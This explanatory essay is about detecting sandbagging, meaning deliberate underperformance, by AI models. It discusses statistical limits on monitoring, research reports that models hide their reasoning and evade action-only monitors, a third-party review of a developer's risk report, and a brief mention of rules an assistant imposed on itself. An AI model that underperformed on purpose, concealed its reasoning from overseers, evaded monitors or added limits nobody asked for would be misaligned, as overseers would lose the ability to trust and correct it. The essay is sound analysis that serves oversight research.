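Searching through a model's failures would be a very inefficient way to find deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. If a model sandbags in one session out of 100,000 and fails honestly in 30% of sessions, there would be about 30,000 honest failures for every deliberate one. An investigator needs a specific idea about when the model would sandbag, such as when the work could lead to its replacement.

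Even then, comparisons based on usage data would be misleading. People who ask for help training a successor model probably bring harder problems than people building websites, so a lower success rate could reflect only that difficulty. A matched experiment such as Du's removes this problem. Usage data can supply realistic tasks for the experiment and show how often the suspected situation arises.

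The model's written reasoning could contain more direct evidence, but it is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In some simulated tests, recent models more often went undetected by a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

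These findings show what models can do under test conditions, and don't show that any model sandbags for ordinary users. They do make a clean transcript less reassuring. Suppose a monitor reads $n$ transcripts, finds no sandbagging, and would catch a share $s$ of real cases. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n \times s}$$

Anthropic's September tests included 800 transcripts in which the grader found no meaningful sign of sandbagging. If the grader catches every case, the sandbagging rate in tests like these is below about 0.4%. If it catches only one in ten, the limit rises to about 4%. Nobody knows what share of cases the grader catches, $s$, because researchers have no collection of natural sandbagging cases to measure it on.

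METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, raises similar doubts. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

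Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Catastrophic harm differs from a badly repaired login test, but assessing either depends partly on whether monitoring would notice a model working against its instructions. Anthropic's failure to find sandbagging in internal use is therefore only modest evidence that there was none.

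Outsiders also can't always tell from a transcript whether the developer set a hidden limit or the model sandbagged, because both can produce the same weaker answer with no explanation. Anthropic's denial in November was harder to accept because it had used a hidden limit in June. The company could let an independent auditor inspect the server records for the disputed sessions, with the customers' permission, to check whether any safeguard had changed the prompt or the model. If none had, the auditor could rerun the tasks without the rules Claude had made for itself and look for sandbagging only in the failures that remained.
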